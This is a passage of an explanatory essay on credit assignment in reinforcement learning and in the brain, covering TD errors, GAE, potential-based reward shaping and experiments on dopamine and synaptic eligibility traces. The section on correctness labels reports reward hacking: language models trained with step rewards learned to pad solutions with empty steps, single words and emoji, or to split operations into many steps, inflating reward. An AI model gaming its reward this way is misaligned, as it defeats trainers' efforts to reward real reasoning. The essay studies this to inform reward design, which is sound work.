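(V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃) + (1 − V₄) = 1 − V₁ = 0.5

Every value except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. The two schemes therefore differ only in whether they copy the 0.5 to every step or divide it among the steps. The correctness labels add up to +2, a total that depends on how many steps the solution has.

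*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the cancellation also works from any later step onward. In PPO with λ = 1, the slip therefore gets −0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.5, the same as under uniform credit. So even with a critic, training can still reward a mistake in a lucky attempt unless the trainer sets λ below 1.

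### All 400 slips together

Uniform credit is wrong about the slip in this attempt but right about slips on average. Of the 400 attempts with a slip, 80 succeed and 320 fail:

(80 × 0.5 − 320 × 0.5) / 400 = −0.3

This is the slip's true advantage, 0.2 − 0.5, which matches the derivation under position one. One slip in five gets a reward, and the penalties for the other four outweigh it. A TD learner with exact values gives the slip −0.3 every time.

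Uniform credit averages +0.2 for checking and −0.425 for carrying on without a check. The true advantages are +0.5 and −0.125. The gap between the two choices is 0.625 in both cases, and that gap determines how strongly training pushes the model toward checking.

Step-level credit can be just as noisy when it depends on how each attempt ended. *AdaStep* (2026) gives two examples from GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken in the same situation. In an online store, an agent chose the correct pack size in two attempts. It bought the item after 8 steps in one, but went back through the search results and took 23 steps in the other. GiGPO gave the same choice +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one. In a task that required a cool pot, an agent cleaned the pot, which doesn't cool it. That action got +4.13 in the one attempt that later succeeded and −0.74 in each of the three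 that failed. The useless action still averaged about +0.5, so four attempts were too few to average out the luck.

### A critic that overrates the slip

The TD errors so far used the true values. Suppose the critic instead estimates a value of 0.6 after the slip, perhaps because the faulty line looks like valid algebra, but estimates every other value correctly.

| Step | TD error with true values | TD error with the bad estimate |
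|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a slip | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Checks and repairs | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Finishes correctly | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The credits still add up to the same total, but one-step TD now gives the slip positive credit, and the repair loses most of its credit. The slip earns this credit in all 400 attempts, 320 of which fail, so collecting more attempts doesn't help. Correct algebra still earns +0.2, so training still favors it, but its lead over the slip has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. If the critic's estimate rose above 0.7, training would favor the slip.

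The blame that the slip no longer receives shifts to the next step, where carrying on without a check now gets −0.525 instead of −0.125. The gap between checking and not checking is still 0.625, so the model learns to repair slips as quickly as before, but it learns much less about avoiding them.

A learner can correct the error by adding later TD errors to the slip's own. The step after a slip now has an average TD error of −0.4, so the slip's average becomes 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. With λ = 0.95, the average is −0.28 if the accurate forecast comes one token later, but stays close to +0.1 if it comes 100 tokens later. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise, because a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

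### The shaping theorem

Trainers often want to reward intermediate steps as well as the outcome. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go badly wrong. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. A language model that earned a bonus for every mistake it fixed, with no penalty for making mistakes, could likewise gain by making mistakes in order to fix them.

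Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The trainer first assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the trainer chose. For example, a bicycle that rides in a circle gets no net reward from F, because the gains on the way out are cancelled by losses on the way back.

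Without discounting, the proof uses the telescoping sum again, so the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ(end) is 0, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the extra rewards can't change which way of solving it scores best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy come out best unless the trainer knows more about the task.

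TD errors have the safe form. If the potential is the value, the extra rewards in the example are 0, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.7, and adding the final reward of 1 to the last of these gives the TD errors 0, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.3. The theorem holds for any potential, including the values from the critic that overrates the slip. With that critic, the slip can still be wrongly rewarded, because one-step TD credit is based on each reward alone, whereas the theorem covers a learner that maximizes the sum of its rewards. Ignoring the later rewards is harmless only when the potential equals the true value, because they then average zero.

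According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the shaping rewards use the same discount factor as the return and the potential is zero at the end. If a polished ending kept a potential of 0.9, the model would earn that 0.9 even when the answer was wrong.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a result that allows it to change, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential and the policy change together. The terms in the sum still cancel if every number the trainer subtracts is the one it added a step earlier. A trainer can ensure this by scoring each attempt with one version of the critic and updating the critic between batches.

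Language-model training also departs from the theorem's other assumptions. *TACO* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when using a tool improves its answer. The paper cites the theorem to support the method's form but does not claim a full guarantee, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and the potential only approximates the value.

### How correctness labels can pay for padding

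Correctness labels are not differences of a potential, so the theorem doesn't cover them. If the model restates the problem 20 times and never answers, its TD errors for those lines are all 0, but the labels add up to +20. A correct three-step solution earns only +4, with +3 from the labels and +1 for the right answer.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening when a process reward model's scores were added to the reward for a right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write many short, empty steps, and eventually single words and emoji. One such solution earned a total reward of 146.42, though a right answer could add at most 1.

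The scorer that Gao and colleagues used had learned from automatic labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which estimate the chance of success. Padding a solution with extra steps can therefore increase the total reward even when the score is a forecast, if training rewards the forecast itself at every step instead of the change in it. One of their proposed remedies uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, which limits the total.

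Rewarding the share of correct steps doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, three of the four steps are correct, or 75%. Adding nine trivially correct steps would raise the share to 12 out of 13, or 92%. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gave this share 40% of the reward, and the model learned to split simple operations into many steps. When the formula instead divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into one step.

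Rahman and colleagues also tried giving a step uniform credit only when the credit agreed with its label. In the example, this removes the slip's undeserved +0.5. But the restatement now gets +0.5 in every success and no penalty in any failure, so its average credit rises from 0 to +0.25. Their model padded its solutions under this rule too, until they added a penalty. They attribute the padding to a judge that missed errors in long solutions, though under this rule padding earns credit on average even with a perfect judge.

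*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which is to score a solution by its worst step. Extra correct lines then can't raise the score. But in the example, the slip's −1 remains the worst score whether or not the model repairs it, so the judge gives no reward for the repair. The trainer would have to add an outcome reward to make repairs worthwhile.

### What the evidence has to decide

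The example took the true success rates as known. No brain or trainer knows them in advance, and the remaining disputes depend on how well each scheme works without them:

- Do dopamine neurons signal changes in a forecast, with later forecasts correcting earlier ones, or does dopamine mark events whose causes the animal should look for?
- How long after a synapse was active can a reward signal still change it?
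- How do animals learn to avoid a taste that made them ill hours later?
- When a model trains on outcomes alone, does it learn to avoid slips, to check more often or simply to write more?
- Do critics and step judges produce better reasoning models than uniform credit, once researchers count the cost of running them?
- Which schemes end up reinforcing repairs, and which reinforce padding or lucky mistakes, when a model trains against them for a long time?

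## Does midbrain dopamine carry a bootstrapped prediction error?

The standard theory makes three claims about dopamine, and an experiment can support one of them without supporting the others:

1. Dopamine reports a prediction error of some kind.
2. The error compares successive forecasts. It contains γV(next) − V(now), so a change in the forecast is enough to move dopamine, even if no reward has arrived.
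3. The error teaches the preceding moment, by correcting the forecast for whatever came just before.

Bootstrapping requires both the second and third claims. If a brain compared each reward with a forecast for that moment alone, as Byrnes once proposed, only the first claim would hold. Dopamine could also track changes in a forecast while a different signal drove learning.

### Blocking and unblocking

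In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome and then added a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this *blocking* and explain it by a lack of surprise, since the first cue already predicted the outcome.

In 2001, Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Wolfram Schultz ran a blocking experiment on monkeys while recording from dopamine neurons. The neurons came to respond to a new picture if the juice that followed it was unexpected, but hardly at all if another picture had already predicted the juice. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used *optogenetics*, which controls neurons carrying a light-sensitive protein, to mimic the missing prediction error in rats. When they made the rats' dopamine neurons fire as an expected reward arrived, the rats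 learned about a new cue even though another cue already predicted the reward. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

This is strong evidence for the first claim, and it shows that dopamine can drive learning. It provides little evidence about successive forecasts, because the error in these experiments came at the reward. A learner that only compared rewards with expectations would behave the same way. ANCCR, the model that traces rewards back to their causes, also reproduces blocking and unblocking in simulations by Jeong and colleagues.

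### When a cue does the teaching

Second-order conditioning is a better test because it involves learning without any reward. After rats have learned that a light predicts food, they also come to respond to a tone played before the light, even though no food follows. On the TD account, the light raises the forecast of food from 0 to perhaps 0.8, and this error of +0.8 raises the forecast for the tone.

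In 2020, Etienne Maes and colleagues briefly silenced rats' dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that predicted food. The rats failed to learn about the cue that preceded it. The researchers also tested whether the dopamine at a cue might be the prediction of food itself. If it were, removing it in a blocking experiment should make the food surprising again and let the rats learn about the added cue, but the rats did not learn about that cue.

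This experiment supports the second and third claims together more directly than any other in behaving animals. But ANCCR can also account for the result. In that model, dopamine at the light marks the light as an event whose causes are worth finding, so without that dopamine the rat would not connect the tone to the light.

### Ramps and the backward shift

Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. When researchers reported this in 2013, it looked like a problem for TD learning, because a correct forecast grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step toward the reward, which makes γV(next) equal to V(now) and the error zero. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that TD learning can produce a ramp if the forecast curves upward more steeply as the reward gets closer. Without discounting, for example, a forecast of 1, 4, 9 and then 16 gives errors of 3, 5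 and 7. This explanation is incomplete without a reason why learning doesn't remove the extra curvature.

In 2020, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues tested whether the dopamine ramp signaled a forecast of reward or a change in that forecast. They moved mice along a virtual corridor toward a reward and sometimes teleported them forward. Dopamine spiked briefly after a teleport, as a signal of change would, rather than jumping to a higher level and staying there, as a forecast would. This favors the second claim, although Jeong and colleagues say that ANCCR can also generate ramps. Floeder and colleagues, from the same laboratory, saw ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves, so any theory of ramps has to explain why they are often absent.

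Amo and colleagues (2022) looked for the backward movement of the error, described in the background section, in mice learning the odor-and-water task for the first time. The dopamine response moved gradually from the time of the water toward the time of the odor, both in the cells' activity and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum. Neither a Monte Carlo learner nor ANCCR, which doesn't divide the delay into separate moments, would show this movement.

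### A circuit that calculates the change in a forecast

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that would do the subtraction. Their preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, covers both dopamine's influence on the striatum and the striatum's influence on dopamine.

For the first, they trained mice with dopamine in place of a reward. An odor lasted one second, and half a second later a light switched on dopamine fibers in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This happened on 75% of trials. Another odor predicted nothing. They adjusted the light for each mouse until it affected dopamine about as much as an 8-microliter drop of water. Water would have engaged learning throughout the brain, so replacing it with light made the effect of dopamine alone easier to see.

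Over many days, five mice developed the three classic signs of a TD error. Dopamine rose at the odor, dipped when the light did not come on, and responded less to the light when the odor had preceded it. Three control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such change.

But these effects were small, with the learned response to the odor only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that stimulating one small area on one side of the brain may have been too weak, or that natural rewards provide something that stimulation doesn't. Some mice moved their faces more after the odor that predicted stimulation, but others showed the change in dopamine with no detectable change in movement.

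They then recorded from the two main types of neuron in the striatum, which carry different dopamine receptors, D1 and D2. After training, D1 neurons in the stimulated area responded more strongly to the odor that predicted stimulation, and the difference lasted through the trial, while D2 neurons did not change in this way. The D1 neurons also didn't respond to the dopamine itself. This is what we would expect of a reward prediction, which should stay high while the animal waits and not rise when the reward comes.

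For the other direction, Campbell and colleagues took untrained mice and drove the D1 neurons directly with seven patterns of light pulses. If D1 activity is the forecast and dopamine is the TD error, each pattern should produce a particular dopamine response:

| D1 stimulation | Dopamine response |
|---|---|
| Switches on, stays steady, switches off | A burst, then a level below baseline, then a dip |
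| Climbs slowly, then stops | A small rise, then a large dip |
| Starts high, then fades | A large burst, then a long period below baseline |
| Steady, at higher pulse rates | Larger bursts and dips, and a lower steady level |

The mice's dopamine matched all of these predictions. This was surprising because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, some of which are dopamine neurons. The burst began within 50 milliseconds, probably because the D1 neurons silenced other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons.

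The steady level below baseline matters because it separates a TD error from a simple rate of change. In continuous time, the error between rewards is

error = rate of change of V + ln(γ) × V

With no discounting, γ is 1 and ln(γ) is 0, so a steady forecast produces no error. With discounting, ln(γ) is negative, so a steady forecast produces a small negative error, because the forecast should have been rising as the reward got closer. Doubling a steady forecast doubles this negative error, which is consistent with the lower dopamine level at higher pulse rates.

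Campbell and colleagues compared several mathematical models of the path from D1 activity to dopamine. A model that applied the TD formula once accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in new data. Leaving the formula out or fixing γ at 1 made the fit worse, and applying the formula more than once did not improve it. Their best estimate of γ, from the dopamine neurons' firing, was 0.53 per second. This is close to an earlier estimate of 0.56 from mice waiting for rewards, but another group's estimate was about 0.9.

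This estimate makes the 5% figure look even smaller. If a reward follows the start of an odor by 1.5 seconds on 75% of trials, then at γ = 0.53 the odor's value is 0.75 × 0.53^1.5, or about 0.29. A fully trained TD learner's response to the cue should therefore be about 29% as large as its response to an unexpected reward, roughly six times the 5% seen in the mice.

In one experiment with real rewards, Campbell and colleagues trained mice to expect water after an odor, then injected a drug that silences neurons into the lateral nucleus accumbens. The dopamine response to the odor shrank and the response to the expected water grew sharply, while responses to unexpected water and to new odors stayed the same. This is what should happen if the drug removed a learned forecast. The circuit therefore seems to contribute to ordinary reward learning, not just to learning from light pulses.

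### What the circuit leaves open

The D1 experiment is very good evidence for the second claim, because a circuit that had learned nothing about the task already subtracted an earlier signal from a later one. The evidence for the third claim is weaker. In the training experiment, dopamine arrived half a second after the odor ended, so it could have strengthened the D1 response to the odor directly, without a later forecast correcting an earlier one. The experiment therefore shows that dopamine can build a forecast, but not that the mice bootstrapped.

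Mesa (2026) collected other researchers' reactions to the study in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, an article for the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, admired the study but said it remains unclear how the brain works out a reward's value to begin with, and how different brain areas use the prediction error. Kauê Costa, co-author of the review cited above, wanted evidence that the stimulation changes what mice choose, because facial movements are a limited measure of learning. He also noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions may have taken part.

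Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, said that the findings don't "totally rule out" his model, which also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. That is fair, but ANCCR as Jeong and colleagues described it in 2022 includes no prediction about what D1 neurons should do. It is compatible with the results, whereas the TD formula predicted their shape in detail. Naoshige Uchida, the senior scientist on the Campbell study, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine.

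### Eleven tests against TD learning

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which ANCCR and the usual TD models make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, where earlier support for the TD theory was strongest. They report that ANCCR predicted the result in all eleven tests.

| Situation | Usual TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sucrose arrives at random, about every 12 seconds | Response to sucrose falls slightly with experience | It grew in every mouse |
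| 2. The same, after a longer wait | Smaller response | Larger response |
| 3. A tone predicts sucrose 3 seconds later | Dopamine at the tone and licking develop together | Dopamine developed long before licking |
| 4. The delay changes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | No significant change |
| 5. The same, at the old 3-second mark | A dip | No dip |
| 6. Sucrose stops coming | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | It outlasted the licking |
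| 7. Extra sucrose comes between tones | No change in the response to the tone | It declined |
| 8. A second tone sounds during the wait | A dip | A weaker but positive response |
| 9. The mouse learns to connect a tone with sucrose | The error moves back through the delay | No moving bump |
| 10. Two cues come before the reward | The later cue gains a response first | Both responses grew together |
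| 11. Light silences dopamine neurons from the second cue to the reward | No learning | Every mouse learned |

Some of these tests are stronger evidence than others. The prediction for test 7 assumes that the learner ignores the time between trials, and a TD model that includes this time predicts the decline. In test 3, licking might lag because a mouse needs a fairly strong prediction of reward before it licks, much as ANCCR requires an association to pass a threshold before it affects behavior. The result of test 1 is harder to explain with TD. A prediction error should be largest when the mouse doesn't expect sucrose at all, yet the response grew with experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth doesn't seem to reflect slow learning that they liked sucrose.

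Test 4 conflicts with the discounting in Campbell's circuit. If γ is 0.53 per second, moving a reward from 3 seconds away to 9 should reduce the cue response to 0.53⁶, or about 2%, of its original size. Even at γ = 0.9, it should fall to 53%. Campbell and colleagues think that individual neurons have their own discount factors, which would make the drop smaller but should not eliminate it.

The missing bump in test 9 contradicts Amo and colleagues' result. Both teams studied mice learning to expect a reward three seconds after a cue began, though one team used odors and the other used tones. Some versions of TD learning produce no bump, so if other laboratories replicate Amo's result, it will be stronger evidence against ANCCR than the missing bump is against TD learning.

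Test 11 is the most serious challenge to the third claim. Dopamine was well below its normal level between the second cue and the reward, so one-step TD learning should have given the first cue a negative value. Instead, every mouse learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to the first cue.

This also seems to conflict with Maes and colleagues, who stopped learning about an earlier cue by silencing dopamine at a later one, but the two experiments differed in whether the animals were rewarded. Maes's rats got no food while they were learning about the earlier cue, so only the later cue could drive their learning. Jeong's mice still got their sucrose every time. Together, the experiments suggest that dopamine at a cue can drive learning when nothing else does, but that animals don't need it when a real reward follows within seconds. ANCCR explains this easily. A TD learner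 with long eligibility traces could also explain it, if the error at the reward reached the first cue directly and outweighed the artificial dip. The mice would then have learned mostly from the outcome, with little bootstrapping.

### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

Another challenge concerns how fast animals learn. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a February 2026 paper from Namboodiri's laboratory, reports training two groups of 19 mice on the same short tone and sucrose reward. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and had six.

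| | 60-second gaps | 600-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Trials before the mouse licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

In both groups, the average mouse learned during its second daily session, even though the first group had about ten times as many trials. The same tenfold ratio appeared with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds. In a version with shocks, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of trials needed for learning to a third.

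The usual TD theory doesn't predict this. The learning rate α is a free parameter, so a modeler could make it proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't explain why the brain would do so. The finding supports ANCCR, which predicts this scaling for the reason given under position four. It doesn't show what the dopamine signal contains at any given moment, so it doesn't test the second claim.

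Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, argue that behavior depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, and that dopamine in the ventral striatum also reflects this information. The 2026 paper agrees that timing matters more than the number of pairings, but finds that learning tracks the time between rewards, whereas earlier work emphasized the ratio described under position four.

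### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested ANCCR where it should have done well. They taught 30 mice that odor A led to water 75% of the time and that odor B led to nothing. On another 40% of trials, nothing happened at all. They then divided the mice into three groups:

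- The first group continued as before.
- The second group got water on 75% of the formerly empty trials, with no warning.
- The third group got the same extra water, but a new odor, C, came before it.

Odor A still led to water 75% of the time in every group, but in the second and third groups only half of all rewards followed odor A. A learner that tracks what fraction of rewards follow odor A, or how much more likely water is with odor A than without it, should respond the same way in those two groups.

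Mice given unannounced water licked less after odor A, and their dopamine response to the odor fell. Mice given announced water licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell much less. Both groups received the same amount of water, so thirst can't explain the difference.

TD learning can explain this through the value of waiting. The dopamine response to odor A depends on how much the odor raises the forecast. If water may arrive at any moment without warning, waiting already has some value, so odor A raises the forecast by less. If an odor precedes every reward, a mouse that hasn't smelled one yet knows that water is at least a few seconds away, so odor A raises the forecast by more.

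In an invented example that ignores later trials, unexpected water is worth 1. The delay after an odor halves the water's value, and the uncertain wait for the next event reduces the water's value to 30%. Odor A is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

| Group | Value just before odor A | Rise at odor A |
|---|---|---|
| No extra water | 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.375) = 0.045 | 0.33 |
| Unannounced extra water | 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.135 | 0.24 |
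| Announced extra water | 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.09 | 0.285 |

The rise shrinks in both groups with extra water, but only half as much when an odor announces it.

Qian and colleagues found other signs that mice track the value of waiting. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after odor B, which signaled that no water was coming soon, and gradually resumed as the next trial approached. On trials when these mice licked more before odor A, their dopamine response to that odor tended to be smaller, though this trend was of borderline statistical significance.

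They then ran ANCCR on the same experiment with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the observed pattern. The model's structure causes the failure, because ANCCR subtracts how common a cue is on average and so does not represent what the mouse expects at a given point in the wait.

### Can any result count against TD learning?

Qian's paper gives some support to Jeong and colleagues' complaint that researchers can choose the states in a TD model freely. A TD model with no states for the waiting period predicted that extra water would make no difference to odor A. One with perfect timing of the wait predicted the same drop in both groups. A third, with overlapping and increasingly blurred time signals, failed at every setting. A model that treated the background as one constant cue gave the right pattern, but only if mice discounted the future more steeply than earlier studies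 had found. In the model that worked best, the wait has two states, early and late, and the mouse gradually becomes more confident that it is in the late one.

Three kinds of TD model failed before the best one succeeded, but each made a definite prediction, and the experiment ruled out some of the models. The charge of unfalsifiability applies to the general idea of TD learning, but not to a version whose states the researcher fixed in advance.

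Qian and colleagues trained small neural networks on the same odors and rewards that the mice received, with TD errors as the only feedback. The networks had to develop their own way of representing the wait instead of using one that researchers had chosen. They reproduced the difference between the two groups, and the larger networks developed something close to the two waiting states. This is the best reply so far, because nobody designed the networks' states to fit the result.

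Namboodiri's laboratory then used the same kind of network to argue against TD learning. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a January 2026 preprint, mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sucrose half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking. Another group heard tone A without sucrose, mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. When tone A started to predict sucrose again, the first group relearned it within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned it.

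ANCCR predicts this. The first group got no rewards, so its backward association stayed intact. In the second group, each reward after tone B was evidence that sucrose could come without tone A. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at those rewards, the mice kept their memory of tone A and relearned it quickly. The TD-trained network did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

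The preprint also offers an explanation for Qian's result. Mice may treat odors A and C as similar because both predict the same water, so a reward after odor C partly protects the memory of odor A. This is plausible because Qian's mice learned about odor C quickly, and Qian's own networks represented the two odors almost identically. But it is an assumption added after the result, which is what Jeong and colleagues criticize in TD models. Each side now has a model that explains its own laboratory's data but needs extra assumptions to explain the other's.

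The two laboratories also interpret dips in dopamine differently. Under TD learning, the dip when an expected reward doesn't come should teach the animal to expect less. The preprint cites an experiment by Burwell and colleagues in which removing the dip made animals stop responding sooner. This result is the opposite of what the third claim implies for negative errors, though it is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons mimicked disappointment.

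### Dopamine that trains actions

Dopamine might teach animals what to do, whereas all of these arguments assume that it teaches them what to expect. In 2023, Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman followed the face and body movements of mice as they learned that a cue predicted water. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to reward was related to how its behavior developed, but not to how its dopamine response to the cue developed. A model in which dopamine sets how quickly the mouse adjusts its actions fitted their results better than one in which dopamine corrects the mouse's predictions. If they are right, dopamine can resemble a prediction error even if the third claim is false.

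In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a different dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum. It reflected how unexpected a movement was, regardless of reward, and they called it an *action prediction error*. The signal strengthens whatever the animal repeatedly does in response to a sound, which helps to form habits. It can't teach an animal which action earns a reward, so the researchers think it works alongside a reward prediction error elsewhere in the striatum.

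Greenstreet's result therefore limits the TD theory to some dopamine neurons without contradicting it. Schultz and colleagues had found the pattern in only 55% to 80% of the neurons they recorded, and Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that it is clearest in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite findings that are harder to explain if dopamine signals only value. Some dopamine neurons respond when a reward is swapped for a different one that the animal likes equally well, and dopamine contributes to learning about cues that never lead to a reward. Dopamine may signal errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of value. Campbell and colleagues found that D1 neurons in two other parts of the striatum had a similar effect on dopamine, so the same circuit might also subtract successive predictions of things other than value.

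### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would have to show whether learning comes from a later forecast or directly from the reward. Neither experiment did this, because Maes's had no reward during the critical stage and Jeong's had a reward only seconds away.

A researcher could combine the two. Mice would first learn that cue 2 predicts a reward. The researcher would then add cue 1 before cue 2, about 20 seconds before the reward. During this second stage, a light would cancel the burst of dopamine at cue 2 in half of the mice. The light should bring dopamine down to its normal level and no further, since the deep dip in Jeong's experiment may have had effects of its own. Rewards would be about ten minutes apart and would stay the same for all the mice.

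| Theory | Cue 2's burst intact | Cue 2's burst cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning with short eligibility traces | Learns about cue 1 | Learns little or nothing |
| TD learning with very long traces | Learns about cue 1 | Also learns |
| ANCCR | Learns about cue 1 | Also learns, perhaps more slowly |

ANCCR's memory should easily cover the gap. Under Floeder and colleagues' rule, rewards ten minutes apart give T = 120 seconds, so a cue's trace would still be at 85% of its strength after 20 seconds. If only the mice with the intact burst learned about cue 1, they must have bootstrapped. If both groups learned equally well, bootstrapping would not be the main way mice bridge such delays, whatever the D1 circuit calculates.

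To answer Costa's objection, the researcher should measure dopamine and also let the mice choose between cue 1 and another cue. Both laboratories should publish their models' predictions beforehand, including the states the TD model assumes and the similarity between cues the ANCCR model assumes. The test works only if the gap is too long for dopamine released at the reward to act directly on the synapses that cue 1 activated, which depends on how long a synapse can still change after it has been active.

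## How far back a synapse can assign credit

Dopamine usually arrives after the activity that led to its release. When a mouse is rewarded for turning its head, the neurons that produced the turn have already fallen silent by the time dopamine spreads through the striatum and reaches many synapses at once. The dopamine can strengthen the right synapses only if each recently active synapse still carries a physical mark of its activity. How long that mark lasts determines how far back a reward can assign credit directly.

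### The three-factor rule

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the standard model. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse gains an eligibility trace, e. The trace doesn't change the synapse's strength, w, by itself. The strength changes only if a third factor, M, arrives before the trace has faded:

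rate of change of e = η × (input activity) × (output activity) − e/τ

rate of change of w = e × M

Here η is a learning rate and τ is the time constant of the trace. Once the activity stops, the trace falls to 37% of its initial value after τ seconds and to 14% after 2τ. The third factor could be dopamine, measured relative to its usual level, so that a burst strengthens synapses that have a trace and a dip weakens them. A synapse with no trace doesn't change, whatever the dopamine level.

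Synaptic traces only partly solve the problem that Schultz and colleagues raised in 1997, that a single broadcast number doesn't contain information about what caused it, because every synapse that was active in the last moment has a trace, whether or not it helped. The helpful synapses stand out only over many repetitions, as their activity precedes dopamine more reliably.

A trace can be too long or too short. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who grasps at a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third try. If the attempts are one second apart and τ is one second, the traces of the failed attempts have decayed to 14% and 37% of their initial strength when the third succeeds. If τ is 20 seconds, they are still at 90% and 95%, and the baby learns the failures almost as well as the success. If τ is far below a second, the trace may vanish before the milk arrives. Modelers therefore assumed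 traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds, long before there was much evidence for them.

### The same trace in TD(λ)

TD learning with eligibility traces goes by the name TD(λ). Each state has a trace, and at every time step the learner does the following:

e(s) ← γλe(s), plus 1 if s is the current state

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s), for every state s

The TD error δ takes the place of dopamine, and λ sets how slowly the traces fade. GAE gives later errors the same fading weights, but it adds them up by looking ahead from each token, so it needs a stored record of the attempt. A trace needs only one number per state or synapse.

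The next table shows the errors on trial 2 of the background section's example of the mouse, the odor and the water, for several values of λ. A λ of 0 is one-step TD learning. With one-second steps and no discounting, a λ of 0.37 corresponds to a τ of 1 second, and a λ of 0.9 to a τ of about 9.5 seconds.

| λ | Odor starts | 1 second | 2 seconds | Water, at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
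| 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With a long trace, the first drop of water directly raises the value of the odor. The learner then has one error at the odor and another at the water, with little error in between.

In 2005, Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues found this pattern in rats. Early in training, dopamine neurons responded to both the cue and the reward it predicted. The researchers could reproduce this with a TD model only if it had long-lasting traces and a low learning rate. Amo and colleagues later found a response that moved gradually backward through the delay, which suggests shorter traces. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an intermediate λ produces both an early response to the cue and some activity between the cue and the reward. But models fitted to dopamine recordings are indirect evidence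 about what happens at a synapse.

### Timing dopamine at a single synapse

Direct measurement was difficult because the fibers that release dopamine in the striatum are intermingled with those that release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, so an electric current sets off both. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, avoided this problem by controlling dopamine and glutamate with different lights. In slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, they watched *dendritic spines*, the tiny bumps that receive most of a neuron's excitatory input and grow as the synapse strengthens.

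Yagishita's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, gives the procedure:

1. A laser pulse released glutamate at a single spine, and an electrode made the neuron fire three times just afterward.
2. The experimenter repeated this pairing ten times in one second.
3. At a chosen delay, blue light made the dopamine fibers release dopamine for about 0.3 seconds.
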